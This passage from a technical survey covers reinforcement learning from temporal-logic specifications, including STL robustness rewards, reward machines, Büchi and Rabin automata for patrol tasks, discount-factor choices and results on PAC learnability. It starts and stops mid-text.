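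The score also comes only at the end of a run and doesn't show which actions raised or lowered it. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, therefore calculate robustness over short windows. They tested this on the cart-pole task, where the usual reward lets an agent drift slowly sideways until time runs out. Their formula required the pole to stay nearly upright, the cart to stay near the centre, and the cart's speed to eventually fall almost to zero. With 15-step windows, the agent learned much earlier in training to balance the pole for longer. But a 15-step window also changes "eventually" to "within 15 steps", so the method works less well for long tasks.

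### High average robustness with frequent failures

A policy can have higher average robustness than another and still fail more often. Suppose an arm must come within 0.2 m of a goal and can use one of two postures. With the first, the arm always gets to 0.15 m from the goal but no closer. With the second, it reaches the goal exactly in 80% of runs but jams 0.3 m away in the other 20%.

| Policy | Robustness in each run | Average robustness | Satisfaction probability |
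|---|---|---|---|
| First posture | 0.05 always | 0.05 | 1 |
| Second posture | 0.2 in 80% of runs, −0.1 in 20% | 0.14 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises average robustness chooses the second posture and fails one time in five, although it could always succeed. The extra accuracy of its successful runs outweighs the failures in the average. If the task is only to get within 0.2 m, that extra accuracy does not help complete it.

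Jones and colleagues offered a proof that the two objectives agree for "eventually" formulas under certain assumptions, mainly that states closer to satisfying the formula have higher robustness. The two postures are a counterexample that meets those assumptions, so the result doesn't hold in general. The proof treats policies as if they differed only in how often they succeed, but the size of their margins can differ too.

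The method of Aksaray and colleagues widens the gap for "eventually". Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards rather than their maximum, so they reward the agent with exp(50r) at each step, where r is the margin. This makes the best step dominate the sum, but it also makes a few very good runs dominate the average. A 1% chance of a margin of 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.01 × exp(15), or about 33,000, while a certain margin of 0.1 gives exp(5), or about 148.

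For "always" formulas, the reward is instead −exp(−50r), where r is the margin. A margin of −0.1 then brings a penalty of about 148 and a margin of 0.1 a penalty of less than 0.01, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid violations and little reason to increase a margin that is already positive. The two-region task used an "always" formula, which may help to explain the 93.6%.

### Monitors that pay at every step

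*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses the problems of units and late rewards. In its logic, the labelling function gives each atomic proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For example, "balanced" is 1 when a pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians. "And" still takes the minimum of its parts, but all the degrees are on the same scale. A program called a reward monitor stores the lowest and highest values so far, which lets it reward the agent with the formula's current value at every step. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives it zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

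They compared these graded monitors with true-or-false ones and with hand-made rewards in 12 environments. They used a separate measure, hidden from the agents, to score how much of the task each run completed. The table gives averages over training for five of the environments.

| Environment | Hand-made reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
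| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain-Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, all but Frozen Lake, though often only slightly. Adalat and Belardinelli note that simple signals often work better on small grids, because a plain distance ignores obstacles. The hand-made reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments, but some hand-made rewards used information that the agents couldn't observe.

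Rewarding the agent at every step also changes the objective. Suppose an agent satisfies "eventually at the goal" to degree 0.9 from the first step of a 100-step run but never fully reaches the goal. Its total reward without discounting is 90. An agent that scores 0 for 50 steps, then fully reaches the goal and scores 1 for the remaining 50, receives only 50.

### Reward machines with clocks

Two other groups combined STL with reward machines, the automata that assign rewards. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use short formulas to trigger the machine's transitions, because the robustness of a long formula gives little information partway through a run. In one test, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. The reward was 1 per step at first,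 2 after the cart had visited A, and 10 in B. Some agents stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step, much like the robot arm that held its brick without stacking it.

The researchers then added a formula that describes being stuck:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0).

The formula is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. The machine ends the episode when this happens. Without this rule, some training runs produced policies that scored about 800. With it, all ten scored about 3,000, which means they completed the task. The formula repaired a faulty reward, but someone had to notice the failure first, and the rewards of 1, 2 and 10 were still chosen by hand.

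Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, use the probability of satisfying the formula as their objective. They reject average robustness because it can favour policies that score highly in a few runs but often violate the formula. Their reward machine keeps a running clock for each deadline the agent still has to meet. It accounts for margins by treating measurements as slightly uncertain. In their worked example, a position on the edge of a region counts as inside with probability 0.5, and a position well inside counts with probability 1.

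According to a theorem in the paper, a policy with a perfect return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a perfect return requires full reward from the first step, which is impossible if the agent must first travel to a target. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover tasks like the ones in the paper's experiments.

Those experiments used a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. The agent had to move to one side, then to the other, without going too far either way. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to a side. The comparison agents received robustness as their reward and either took up to 500 past observations as input or used a neural network with memory.

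On the simpler task, the new method quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate and outperformed the other methods everywhere except on one robot arm, where they were competitive. With the 30-step deadline, the other methods did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible rate. However, the machine has only 50 clocks and counts any further deadline as missed.

The competing methods differed from the new one in both reward and memory, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. Some evidence comes from another test, in which Bozkurt and colleagues removed the margins from their machine, so that each predicate was simply true or false. The agents satisfied the formula almost as often, but usually by a smaller margin.

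## A patrol robot that must return to the same place forever

The robots that fetched coffee and made toast could finish their tasks, but some tasks never end. Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to a checkpoint b and never enter a danger zone d:

GF b ∧ G ¬d.

No finite record can show that the robot has succeeded, so a designer can't wait until the task is complete to give the reward. The designer has to give rewards along the way, and it is hard to choose them so that the policy with the highest total reward is the one most likely to patrol forever.

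### Acceptance by infinitely many visits

The automaton for this task has three states. It starts in u₀, which means the robot is away from the checkpoint. It moves to u₁ when the robot reaches b, and back to u₀ when the robot leaves. If the robot ever enters d, the automaton moves to u₂ and stays there. The state u₁ is accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits u₁ infinitely often. An automaton with this rule is called a Büchi automaton. The coffee automaton, by contrast, only had to reach its final state once.

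How often the robot returns doesn't matter, as long as it never stops returning. An ordinary discounted reward can still favour a gamble over a reliable loop, as in the example from Voloshin and colleagues. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar case with two policies. The first always reaches an accepting state every ten steps. The second has a 50% chance of visiting an accepting state at every step, forever, and a 50% chance of never reaching one. With a reward of 1 for each accepting step and γ = 0.99, the first policy has a return of about 10.5 and the second has an expected return of 50.

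Some formulas need a more complicated automaton than a deterministic Büchi automaton. One example is FG b, which requires the robot to eventually reach b and stay there forever. If a deterministic Büchi automaton could check this formula, someone could keep the robot at b until the automaton reached an accepting state, move the robot away for one step, bring it back and keep it at b until the automaton reached an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept the run even though the robot keeps leaving b.

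A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this problem by adding a guess. The automaton for FG b starts in q₀, where it ignores the robot's position. At any step, the agent may guess that the robot will stay at b from now on. It does this by taking an extra action that moves the automaton to an accepting state, q₁, without moving the robot. The automaton stays in q₁ while the robot is at b, but moves to a dead end if the robot leaves. After the guess, the automaton is deterministic.

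The agent can't take back a wrong guess, but it can guess differently on the next run. Bozkurt and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on LTL that a robot might guess too early and still park, in which case it satisfies the formula but the automaton rejects the run. This doesn't affect the best achievable probability, because another policy makes the same movements and guesses later.

Some nondeterministic automata require guesses about future events, which no agent can make reliably. Every LTL formula has a limit-deterministic automaton that avoids this problem. The patrol task doesn't require any guesses.

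### The error in the Rabin rewards

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, had used deterministic Rabin automata instead. These can express every LTL formula, but their acceptance rule is more complicated. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs, each made up of a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. For FG b, the good set is "at b" and the bad set is "anywhere else".

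Sadigh and colleagues turned this rule directly into rewards. The agent earns a positive reward in a good state, a penalty in a bad one, and 0 elsewhere, and it trains separately on each pair. They offered a proof that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair the agent will find such a policy whenever the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

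Hahn and colleagues showed that this is false and that the method can miss the best policy. Bozkurt and colleagues trace the failures to automata with several pairs and to regions where the agent can stay forever without satisfying the formula.

An invented building shows what goes wrong with several pairs. A robot must eventually settle in a red room or a blue room, written FG red ∨ FG blue. A lift takes it to one of two floors at random:

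- On the first floor, it can stay in a red room or circulate between a blue room and a white one.
- On the second floor, it can stay in a blue room or circulate between a red room and a white one.

A robot that stays put on both floors always satisfies the formula. The automaton has one pair for red and one for blue. The rewards for the red pair are positive in red and negative in every other colour. On the second floor, staying in the blue room brings a penalty at every step, while circulating alternates between a penalty and a reward, so the robot circulates and fails. Under the rewards for the blue pair, it makes the same mistake on the first floor. Each policy succeeds half the time, whatever the penalty and the discount factor.

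The reward can also fail with a single pair. Suppose the robot may enter the danger zone a finite number of times, and must cross it once to get from a hall to the checkpoint, where it can then stay. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 200 and γ = 0.99, the discounted future rewards at the checkpoint total less than 100, so the robot stays in the hall forever. Raising γ to 0.996 would fix this, but a large enough penalty would keep the robot in the hall again, even though the theorem allowed any larger penalty.

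### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no bad states to penalise. They also added an artificial final state to the product MDP. Whenever the agent takes an accepting step, the run ends in this state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent is trained to maximise the probability of reaching the final state.

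After n accepting steps, the run has ended in success with probability 1 − ζⁿ. This approaches 1 as n grows, so a robot that patrols forever succeeds with probability 1, but one that stops after a few visits will probably never reach the final state.

| Visits to b | Score at ζ = 0.99 | Score at ζ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
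| Forever | 1 | 1 |

The 300-visit row shows the weakness of the method. Suppose the robot can choose between two patrol routes. On the north route, a door is jammed with probability 0.1, and otherwise the robot can patrol forever. On the south route, the floor always collapses after 300 visits. The north route satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the south route never does. But at ζ = 0.99 the south route scores 0.95 and the north route 0.9, so the robot learns to take the south route.

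Any ζ above about 0.9924 gives the right answer here. If the floor lasted for 3,000 visits, ζ would have to be above about 0.9992. Hahn and colleagues proved that a large enough ζ exists for every environment and formula, but Alur and colleagues noted in 2021 that the minimum depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. In practice, people choose a large default value. A very large ζ slows learning, though, because at ζ = 0.999 only one accepting step in a thousand produces a success to learn from.

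Bozkurt and colleagues raise a second problem. Without discounting, Q-learning may not find the right probabilities. If all the estimates start at 1, a robot that circles an empty corridor forever will never lower them, because each estimate is updated to match the estimate for the next position, which is also 1.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues removed the artificial final state and used two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. Everywhere else, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1. If γ were exactly 1, the total reward for n accepting steps would be 1 − γ_Bⁿ, the same as in Hahn and colleagues' method with ζ = γ_B. Because γ is slightly below 1, the estimates for an empty corridor now shrink towards the correct value, 0.

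With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, a robot that returns to b every ten steps has a return of about 0.92, counting from its first visit. A policy that is always at b in half of its runs and never in the others has an expected return of 0.5. The more reliable policy has the higher return, unlike with a single discount factor.

But if the reliable robot needs 1,000 steps for each round, its return falls to about 0.10, and the unreliable policy again has the higher return. So γ has to suit the length of the patrol, just as γ_B has to suit the number of visits a failing robot can make. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the return approaches the satisfaction probability if both factors approach 1 and γ does so faster. How close they need to be again depends on the environment.

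Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to turn this dependence into a usable rule. They write U for the largest reward in an accepting state, and their rule is

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + F).

C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets stuck in failure. N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in a run that has settled into success, and F is the expected number of non-accepting steps before it settles. In one of the paper's grid worlds, C and F are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Agents tested on this grid did not find the best policy with U = 0.5 or with γ = 0.9, while the more cautious values U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm.

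The rule shows which features of the environment matter, but it isn't always strict enough. If the floor collapses after 300 visits, the rule gives U = 1/300. With that reward at every visit and γ close to 1, the collapsing route scores 1 − (299/300)³⁰⁰, or about 0.63, which is higher than the score of any route that succeeds with probability 1/2.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also suggest estimating an upper bound on C by dividing the number of states by the smallest transition probability, but this estimate can be far too low. Suppose a robot moves forward or returns to b with equal probability at each step, and is trapped only after ten forward moves in a row. It visits b 1,024 times on average before it is trapped. With 11 states and a smallest probability of 0.5, the estimated bound is 22.

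### Why average reward is not enough by itself

One way to avoid these problems with discounting is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. Delays are then not penalised, because no finite number of steps at the start affects the average. This works for plain "eventually" and "always", but not for repeated visits. With a reward of 1 for each step at b, a robot that returns every ten steps averages only 0.1, while the policy that is always at b in half of its runs averages 0.5.

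A reward machine can improve on this. For example, it could give a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps after each visit, so a robot that returns every ten steps would average 1. But a robot that needs 1,000 steps per round would average only about 0.1. A larger machine could continue the reward for longer, but any finite machine has some limit.

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels, such as "at b", works for GF b in every environment. The proof has four steps:

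1. Because the machine has finitely many states, it eventually repeats a loop of states if it reads "at b" at every step, and also if it reads "not at b" at every step.
2. Every loop of the first kind must have a higher average reward than every loop of the second kind. Otherwise, in an environment where the robot chooses between them, the machine would not favour the right choice. There are finitely many loops, so there is a smallest gap between the two kinds.
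3. Now take a patrol that spends a very long time away from b, visits it once, and repeats this forever. It satisfies the formula, but its average can be as close as one likes to that of a loop with no visits.
4. Finally, offer the robot a gamble that puts it at b forever with a probability slightly below 1, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The gamble has a higher average reward than the slow patrol, but a lower satisfaction probability.

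This proof depends on fixing the machine first and then designing a patrol that is too slow for it. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

### A reward machine that remembers transitions

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, showed that a temporal-logic objective can be translated into average rewards so that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective. Their reward machine reads the robot's states and actions as well as the labels, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

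The machine needs memory. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that refuels once and then drives around forever has the same average reward as a car that never refuels, because a single visit doesn't change the average over an endless drive.

The construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Suppose there are two places, a hall and the checkpoint, and at each step the patrol robot can either stay where it is or move to the other.

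1. Combine the environment with a Rabin automaton for the formula to get a product MDP.
2. Find the accepting end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the robot can remain forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if it contains a good state and no bad state from the same Rabin pair. The hall and the checkpoint together form one.
3. Choose one action for each state, so that the robot still travels through the whole component. In this example, it always moves.
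4. Pay 1 for every step in the component as long as the robot takes the chosen actions. If it ever takes a different one, pay 0 from then on.

Without step 3, the robot could earn 1 per step by standing in the hall forever, because the hall belongs to an accepting component. With step 3, it keeps earning 1 per step only if it keeps moving, so it keeps returning to b. The robot earns this reward on every step of the round, including those away from b, so slow and fast patrols both average 1. A run therefore averages either 1 or 0, and a policy's expected average reward is the probability that its run settles into a rewarded routine. No policy's expected average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and some policy's equals the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve.

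If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to record every transition the robot has made so far. It searches these transitions for components as if no others existed. At first it finds none and gives no reward. Once the robot has gone from the hall to the checkpoint and back, the machine finds a closed loop and starts giving a reward of 1 per step. The rewards stop if the robot deviates, but they can resume if it discovers a new transition, because the machine then searches again.

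The machine can reward a loop that isn't safe. Suppose that moving from the hall leads to the danger zone once in a thousand attempts. The machine rewards the patrol until the first accident, then records the new transition and stops giving rewards. These early rewards don't affect the result, because a finite number of them doesn't change the long-run average. A robot that receives a reward of 1 forever repeats the same actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 it sees all their possible outcomes and the loop is closed.

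The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues, because the machine is built for a known set of states and actions. Under the translation, a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best.

The drawback is that the machine can be very large, because it has to record which transitions the robot has made. The hall and the checkpoint, with two actions and three automaton states, allow 24 transitions in the product MDP, so there are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible records. Most of these never occur, but the number of possible records doubles with each additional transition. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine doesn't need this record and is about as small as the automaton.

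### Learning with rising discount factors

An exact translation is useful only if an algorithm can maximise the average reward. Earlier algorithms had proofs only for restricted environments, typically ones where the agent can always return to earlier states. A reward machine violates that assumption, because once the robot enters the danger zone, the machine can't return to an earlier state.

Le and colleagues gave the first proof that covers all finite environments. Their algorithm runs in rounds. In round k, it uses a standard method to solve a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, allowing an error of 1/k in the return and a 1/k² probability of failure. In any finite environment, the best discounted policies also have the best average reward once the discount factor is above some threshold. The algorithm doesn't need this threshold as an input, because γ eventually passes it. The failure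 probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal.

In the four-state example with ε = 0.005, waiting beats the gamble only if γ is above about 0.995. The best discounted policy would be to gamble in the first 200 rounds and to wait from round 202 onwards. With ε = 0.001, the switch would come after about 1,000 rounds. Someone watching the algorithm could not tell whether the switch had happened, and no algorithm can state in advance how many samples will be enough. The result still settles whether optimal policies for LTL formulas can be learned without any knowledge of the transition probabilities.

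### Rewarding progress between visits

Rewards for accepting states are also sparse, so several groups have used the automaton to provide earlier or more frequent feedback.

Shao and Kwiatkowska combined their rewards with experience reuse, which uses each move to update the estimates for every automaton state. They tested this on a frozen lake of 64 tiles, where the robot slips sideways two times out of three. The robot had to keep returning to one of two camps without ever falling into a hole. Their methods with experience reuse found the best policy after about 150,000 steps. Three earlier methods, including those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues, had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Shao and Kwiatkowska calculated each policy's exact probability of satisfying the specification with a model checker, a program that works from a full description of the environment.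 This is stronger evidence than a count of successful test runs, because the patrol never ends and a test run can only cover part of it.

They also let the reward grow with the number of accepting visits so far, up to a limit. In the grid world above, some accepting states are easy to reach but lead to a dead end. Small early rewards make these states less attractive. In a larger office world, training converged in 96.8 seconds with growing rewards alone, 70.2 seconds with experience reuse alone, and 27.5 seconds with both.

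*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CyclER, a method that rewards the agent for completing part of a round. CyclER first lists the paths through the automaton that lead from the start to an accepting state, and from one accepting state to the next. After each run, it checks how far the agent got along each path and uses the most favourable one to assign rewards. Each transition on a path of length n gives a reward of 1/n, but only once until the agent next reaches an accepting state, so the agent gets no extra reward for going back and forth over the same stretch.

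In one of their examples, the agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding a blue one. It visits red, then green, and the run ends. The automaton has three paths to its accepting state:

- Being in all three regions at once takes one transition. The agent didn't make it, so this path earns 0.
- Visiting red, then being in green and yellow at once, takes two transitions. The agent made the first, so this path earns 1/2.
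- Visiting red, then green, then yellow takes three transitions. The agent made two, so this path earns 2/3.

CyclER chooses the last path and pays 1/3 for each of the two visits. A reward for accepting states alone would have paid nothing.

Shah and colleagues tested this in three continuous environments. The agents also received a reward unrelated to the formula, such as a bonus for passing through certain areas, but satisfying the formula was supposed to take priority. The table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state per run.

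| Reward for the formula | Coloured regions | Robot visiting four zones | Robot pressing two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER, with the separate reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Accepting states only, with the separate reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Accepting states only, without the separate reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Two robustness-based rewards, with the separate reward | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

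Without CyclER, agents in the coloured regions ignored the formula and collected 103 bonus points, compared with 45 with CyclER. The formula had removed one set of weights, but combining it with another reward meant the designer still had to choose how much weight the formula gets. At a weight of 100, even CyclER agents never completed a round, while at 400 they averaged 2.1 visits and collected fewer bonuses.

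In the two robot environments, CyclER also rewarded movement towards the next region or button, one automaton transition at a time. It measured this movement with the same margins used in robustness. The robustness-based methods applied the margins to whole runs or short windows, and their agents improved those scores without completing a single round.

In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) instead derive a potential-based bonus from the automaton. They initially assume that every transition the automaton allows is equally likely at each step. This assumption is usually far too optimistic, but it gives each automaton state a value before the robot has completed any part of the task.

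Suppose a robot must visit post a, then post c, and repeat this forever without entering the danger zone. While the robot still has to reach a, the automaton can stay where it is, move on or fail, and the method gives each a probability of 1/3. It treats the other stages the same way. With eventual discounting at γ = 0.99, the values are 0.33 before post a, 0.66 before post c, 1.33 when a round is complete and 0 in the danger zone. Reaching post a therefore brings a bonus of 0.33, and entering the danger zone from there brings a penalty of 0.66. The robot receives this feedback even if it has never completed a round. It loses the bonuses again when the next round begins, so they don't change which policy is best, provided that policy keeps reaching accepting states.

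The method then corrects its assumption as the robot gains experience. In the small grid worlds, the initial assumption counted as much as 1,000 observations. If the robot spends 9,000 steps without reaching post a or the danger zone, the estimated chance of reaching a in one step falls from 0.33 to about 0.03.

Bagatella and colleagues found that the bonus helped most when a grid world had long corridors or many zones to visit in order. They also tested it on three simulated robots: a four-legged robot, an arm that had to line up three cubes, and a cheetah-like robot that had to do front flips indefinitely. The results were noisier there, but the bonus was about as good as the best alternatives on the easier tasks and tended to do better on the harder ones. Experience reuse was less effective here than in the grids, possibly because it can create combinations of robot state and automaton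 state that could never occur.

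## Two environments that a fixed number of trials may fail to tell apart

Le and colleagues' algorithm eventually learns the best patrol, but nobody can say in advance how many trials it will need. Yang and colleagues showed that a better algorithm would not remove this uncertainty. Their argument starts from two very small environments.

### One rare step that matters

Both environments have a start state, a goal h and a trap q. The agent can never leave the goal or the trap, and its task is F h, "eventually reach h". At the start it has two actions, and the environments differ only in where those actions lead:

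| | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | Goal with probability p, otherwise stay | Trap with probability p, otherwise stay |
| Environment B | Trap with probability p, otherwise stay | Goal with probability p, otherwise stay |

In A, an agent that always takes a₁ reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is. In B, the same is true of a₂. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and a step that leaves it at the start looks the same in both. Only a step into the goal or the trap is informative, and the chance of seeing at least one in N steps is at most

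1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, this probability is about 1%, so the other 99% of the time the algorithm has to guess which of the two environments it is in.

No policy is good in both environments. Every policy eventually leaves the start, and the action it takes then leads to the goal in one environment and to the trap in the other. Its probabilities of satisfying the specification in A and B therefore add up to 1, so a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in A succeeds 5% of the time in B. Any algorithm will, in at least one of the two environments, have at most a 50.5% chance of having learned a good policy after 10,000 steps.

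To raise that chance to 90% in both environments, an algorithm needs at least ln(0.2)/ln(1 − p) steps. That is 16 steps for p = 0.1, about 1,600 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of steps is enough for every p.

### Which formulas have a guarantee

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) algorithm lets the user choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. It then needs only a fixed number of samples to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose score is within ε of the best. That number may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also require it to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

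They prove that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finite-horizon. This rules out a guarantee for F goal, G up and the patrol task, among others. The result applies even to an algorithm that can jump to any state and try any action there, which a real robot can't do.

The two environments prove the theorem for F h. To extend the proof, Yang and colleagues showed that every infinite-horizon formula has a repeating behaviour whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. In the patrol task, for example, a robot that has completed a million rounds can still enter the danger zone.

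They then relabel the two environments to match. For G up, the pole is upright at the start and in h, and falls in q. Since the agent leaves the start with probability 1, satisfying G up means reaching h, and the agent faces the same choice as before. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm works for all "always" formulas. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers each infinite-horizon formula separately.

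For finite-horizon formulas, Yang and colleagues combine the environment with an automaton and give a reward of 1 for success within the horizon H. An existing PAC algorithm can learn from this reward. The number of samples it needs grows with up to the fourth power of H, so doubling H can multiply that number by 16.

With a deadline, the rare step is no easier to find, but missing it reduces the probability of success by less. If the agent must reach h within 1,000 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only 0.1% of the time. A policy that takes the wrong action therefore does at most 0.1 percentage points worse.

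### Small errors in the transition probabilities

A learning algorithm never knows the transition probabilities exactly, and for infinite-horizon formulas, even a tiny error in them can make the calculated policy useless. Alur and colleagues demonstrate this with a safety formula, and a similar example shows how it happens.

A robot must never enter a danger zone, and it has two actions. "Stay" keeps it where it is, but with a small probability it slips into the danger zone. "Leave" takes it into the danger zone, but with the same probability it slips into a place that is safe forever. The table compares the two actions when slips are impossible and when they happen once in a million steps. The discounted return uses a reward of 1 for each safe step and γ = 0.99.

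| | No slips | One slip in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability of always staying | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfaction probability of leaving at once | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Discounted return of always staying | 100 | 99.99 |
| Discounted return of leaving at once | 1 | 1.0001 |

If slips are possible, a robot that stays forever will eventually slip, so leaving becomes the better action. An algorithm that wrongly estimated the chance of a slip at one in a million would choose to leave and fail every time. Discounted returns barely differ between the two environments, as in the four-state example, and staying has the higher return in both. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards because of this stability.

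Alur and colleagues used this difference to rule out a family of translations from formulas to discounted rewards. A useful translation would ensure that a policy with a nearly optimal return also satisfies the formula with nearly optimal probability. They proved that no translation can do this for "always" formulas if each step of the translated task uses at most one step of the original environment.

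### The effect in existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues tested 15 algorithms, which combined five ways of turning formulas into rewards with three standard learning methods. The rewards included those of Sadigh and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues. One test used environments like A and B, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 steps of training. The researchers repeated the training many times and counted how often the learned policy's satisfaction probability came within 0.1 of the best possible.

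For each value of p, this share rose from near 0 to near 1 during training. But smaller values of p delayed the rise and steeply increased the number of steps needed to reach a 90% share. Results were similar in a grid world where the robot often failed to move and some cells were traps.

These experiments show the theorem's practical consequence for an engineer, who knows the number of training steps but not p, and so can't tell how far learning has progressed. They can't prove that learning is impossible, and the algorithms did succeed with enough training.

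### Facts that restore a guarantee

The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, assume that it knows a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. They consider this a light assumption in many settings. In models of chemical reactions, for example, researchers typically know bounds on the reaction rates.

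The algorithm needs p_min to recognise a dead end, because without it no number of tries would be enough. Suppose the agent keeps circling among a few states. If one of its actions could lead out, that exit would have a probability of at least p_min, so the chance of missing it in n tries of that action is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, 688 tries of each action reduce this chance to below 0.1%.

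The algorithm also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability. In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and in five tries the agent reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. The margin of error at the chosen confidence level is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and that of the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05. An earlier algorithm with the same assumption would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

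Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks, some of which included an opponent. The gap between the bounds fell below 0.1 on six of them. On five others it stayed at 1, so the algorithm could guarantee nothing. They then also gave the algorithm the number of possible next states for each action, so it could detect when it had observed them all. With this information, the gap fell below 0.1 on all 16 and below 0.01 on 15.

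Other researchers start from different facts. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the recurrence time, roughly how long a run must be to show, with high probability, the behaviour it will repeat forever. The number of samples its algorithm needs is polynomial in this time. Svoboda and colleagues (2024) use the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps a successful run takes to reach the goal.

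In environments A and B, an engineer who knew any of these facts could tell roughly how small p is. If p is one in a million, so is p_min, and the expected conditional distance is a million steps. The agent needs about 4.6 million steps to have a 99% chance of leaving the start, so the recurrence time is of that order. Any of these numbers would be enough for the engineer to see that 10,000 steps are far too few. But they are properties of the environment that the agent is supposed to learn about, and Ashok and colleagues note that calculating the mixing time, a similar quantity, can be as hard as the original problem.

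Majumdar and colleagues (2025) instead bound the regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. They too assume a known minimum transition probability, and use it to work out which transitions are possible. Their guarantee implies that the average shortfall per attempt goes to zero, but the agent may never stop making mistakes. For example, the average would still go to zero if the agent used a bad policy only on attempts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

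### Guessing the missing number

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method of Ashok and colleagues but doesn't assume that p_min is known. Its algorithm works in stages, lowering its guess for p_min at each one. In stage k, it sets the guess, the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ all to 1/2ᵏ.

Each stage begins with a batch of simulated runs, which the algorithm uses to estimate the transition probabilities. It merges each group of states in which the agent could circle forever into a single state, because otherwise the upper bound could stay too high. It then calculates the bounds and chooses a policy. The proof that this works has three steps:

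1. At some stage, the guess falls below the true p_min. From then on, a large enough batch of runs gives each stage a PAC guarantee.
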